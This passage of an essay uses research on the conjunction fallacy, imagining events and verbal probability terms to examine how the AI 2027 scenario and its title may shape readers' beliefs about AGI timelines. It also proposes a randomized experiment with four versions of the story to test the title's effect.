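The clip gives a different impression in the 80,000 Hours video. Floyd describes a month-by-month prediction and says "the world sat up and listened", and the video then cuts to Vance saying he is worried about "this stuff" and has read the paper. His words are genuine and in their original order, but without the list of threats, viewers would naturally assume that "this stuff" meant AI 2027. A year later, Rodriguez and Cox wrote only that Vance had read the scenario, which is all his remark supports.

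### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

A chain of events can't be more probable than any one of its parts, but people often judge it to be. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy and tested for it in people who should have been unlikely to make it.

Their subjects were 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains, each group of analysts rated only one of two statements, so nobody could compare them:

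| Statement about 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The USA and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| Russia invades Poland, and the USA and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.47% |

The averages are geometric means, which a few very high guesses distort less than they would ordinary averages. The analysts gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the suspension alone. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that they should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four because of the added detail. A factor of four would bring 0.47% down to about 0.12%, just below the figure for the suspension alone.

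One objection is that the two groups had different information. Analysts who read about Poland learned of a plausible reason for a break in relations, and those who saw the shorter statement may not have thought of one. The first group's higher estimate would then be sensible, and the second group's mistake would be a lack of imagination. Tversky and Kahneman themselves mentioned this as one cause of the effect.

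The objection matters for AI 2027 because people who had never considered how an AI might gain power may reasonably think a takeover more likely after reading a plausible account of one. They would clearly be wrong only if they thought the whole plot more likely than its ending alone.

People might also take "probable" to mean something like "makes a good story". To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman had students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. A student won $25 if a chosen sequence turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green to the front of that sequence. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so choosing it could only reduce the chance of winning. About 65% of the students who played for real money preferred it to the other options, probably because it had more green in it.

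The size of the effect depends on how researchers word the question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's paper partly supports Gigerenzer. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did.

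Later experiments did not settle the matter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) was a collaboration between two opponents in the dispute and an arbiter, who still found the conjunction fallacy in some frequency questions. The opponents could not agree on why. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 1,032 people. They found the fallacy again with Linda, a fictional woman who people tend to think is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but not with another character, James. The fallacy is real, but researchers can't assume it will appear with every story.

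### Imagining an election

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People who had imagined a candidate winning thought his victory more likely than did those who had imagined his opponent winning. He found a similar effect when students imagined a good or a bad season for a football team.

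Alexander hoped for something like this when he told Patel that a concrete story would make AGI within a few years feel less absurd. But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those given vague symptoms, such as a malfunctioning nervous system, thought it less likely than students who had not tried to imagine the disease at all. So the race ending might seem more believable to readers who can picture drones and robot factories, and less believable to those who struggle to imagine a superintelligence.

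### What people hear in "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns fixed meanings to its words for probability, such as "very likely" for a chance of more than 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the writers meant. Their answers varied widely, and many people gave figures well below 90% for "very likely".

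A later study by Budescu and colleagues (2014) in 24 countries and 17 languages found that people tend to interpret the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intends. Printing the numerical range next to each word improved their answers.

This makes it hard to guess how audiences understood the news coverage of AI 2027. If people take strong words to mean less than they say, a headline that AI "will" destroy humanity may leave them less than certain. If they also take words for small chances to mean larger ones, a cautious phrase such as "could emerge by 2027" may suggest a higher probability than the journalist intended. Numbers would probably have helped in AI 2027's footnote too, for example "Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 40% chance of this by the end of 2027", but only for people who opened it, whereas Budescu and his colleagues showed the sentences directly to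 their readers.

The experiments are least helpful for judging the effect of a story's date. The analysts in 1982 all rated events in 1983, and the long and short statements differed only in whether they mentioned the invasion. The result suggests that a detailed path can make an ending seem more likely, but it doesn't suggest that a date in the title makes people expect the ending sooner. The experiments also used very short materials, and someone who spends hours with AI 2027 and its supplements may react quite differently from an analyst who spends a minute on one sentence.

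### A test with two titles

Researchers could test the effect of the year directly. They would recruit people to read "a story about the future of AI" and then randomly give each of them one of four versions:

| Title | Authors' later medians in a footnote | Authors' later medians in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Version A | Version B |
| *What Superintelligence Looks Like* | Version C | Version D |

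The authors had considered the alternative title. The months inside the story would stay the same, so that only the title and the position of the caveat varied. Another group would read an unrelated text, to show what people believe without reading the story.

Researchers should assign the versions after people have agreed to take part. 80,000 Hours tried several titles for its video on YouTube, but a title there also affects who clicks. If viewers who saw different titles gave different answers, they might have disagreed before watching the video.

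Afterwards, everyone would answer questions like these, with the milestones defined:

1. By what year did the lead author think there was a 50% chance of AGI?
2. What chance do *you* think there is of AGI by the end of 2027?
3. By what year do you think there is a 50% chance of AGI?
4. What is the chance that AI kills most people by the end of 2030?
5. Does the story have one ending or two?

The first question tests understanding, and the correct answer is 2028, Kokotajlo's median at publication. A reader can answer correctly and still think Kokotajlo is badly wrong. The next two questions ask what the reader believes, once with a fixed date and once with a fixed probability, as in the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). For answers given in years, researchers should compare medians rather than means, because a few people name very distant years. In one set of answers from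 the public in that survey, the median was 2050 but the mean was 2118.

To check for the conjunction fallacy, a random half of each group would rate the complete race ending, including the Chinese theft and the treaty, instead of answering the fourth question. If they gave higher probabilities than the half who rated only the deaths, they would be making the same error as the analysts.

The survey also helps with the number of people needed. Its percentage answers had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they varied, of up to 28.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two titles, at the usual 5% significance level, each title needs about

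2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 28.5² ÷ 5² ≈ 510 readers.

That is 1,020 people across the four versions, about as many as answered the Swedish survey. The group that reads the unrelated text would add to that total, and detecting smaller effects would require even more people.

If readers of *AI 2027* attributed an earlier date to the lead author than readers of the other title did, the year in the title would be responsible. If both groups answered "2027", the dates in the story would be a more likely cause. If readers of versions B and D did better, that would mean the authors should have put the caveat in the main text from the start. The researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, because people may remember the year for longer than the caveat.

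Participants paid to finish a text would still differ from the average viewer of the 80,000 Hours video, who stopped watching after about ten minutes. In a second round, the researchers could show the video instead and let people stop whenever they liked.
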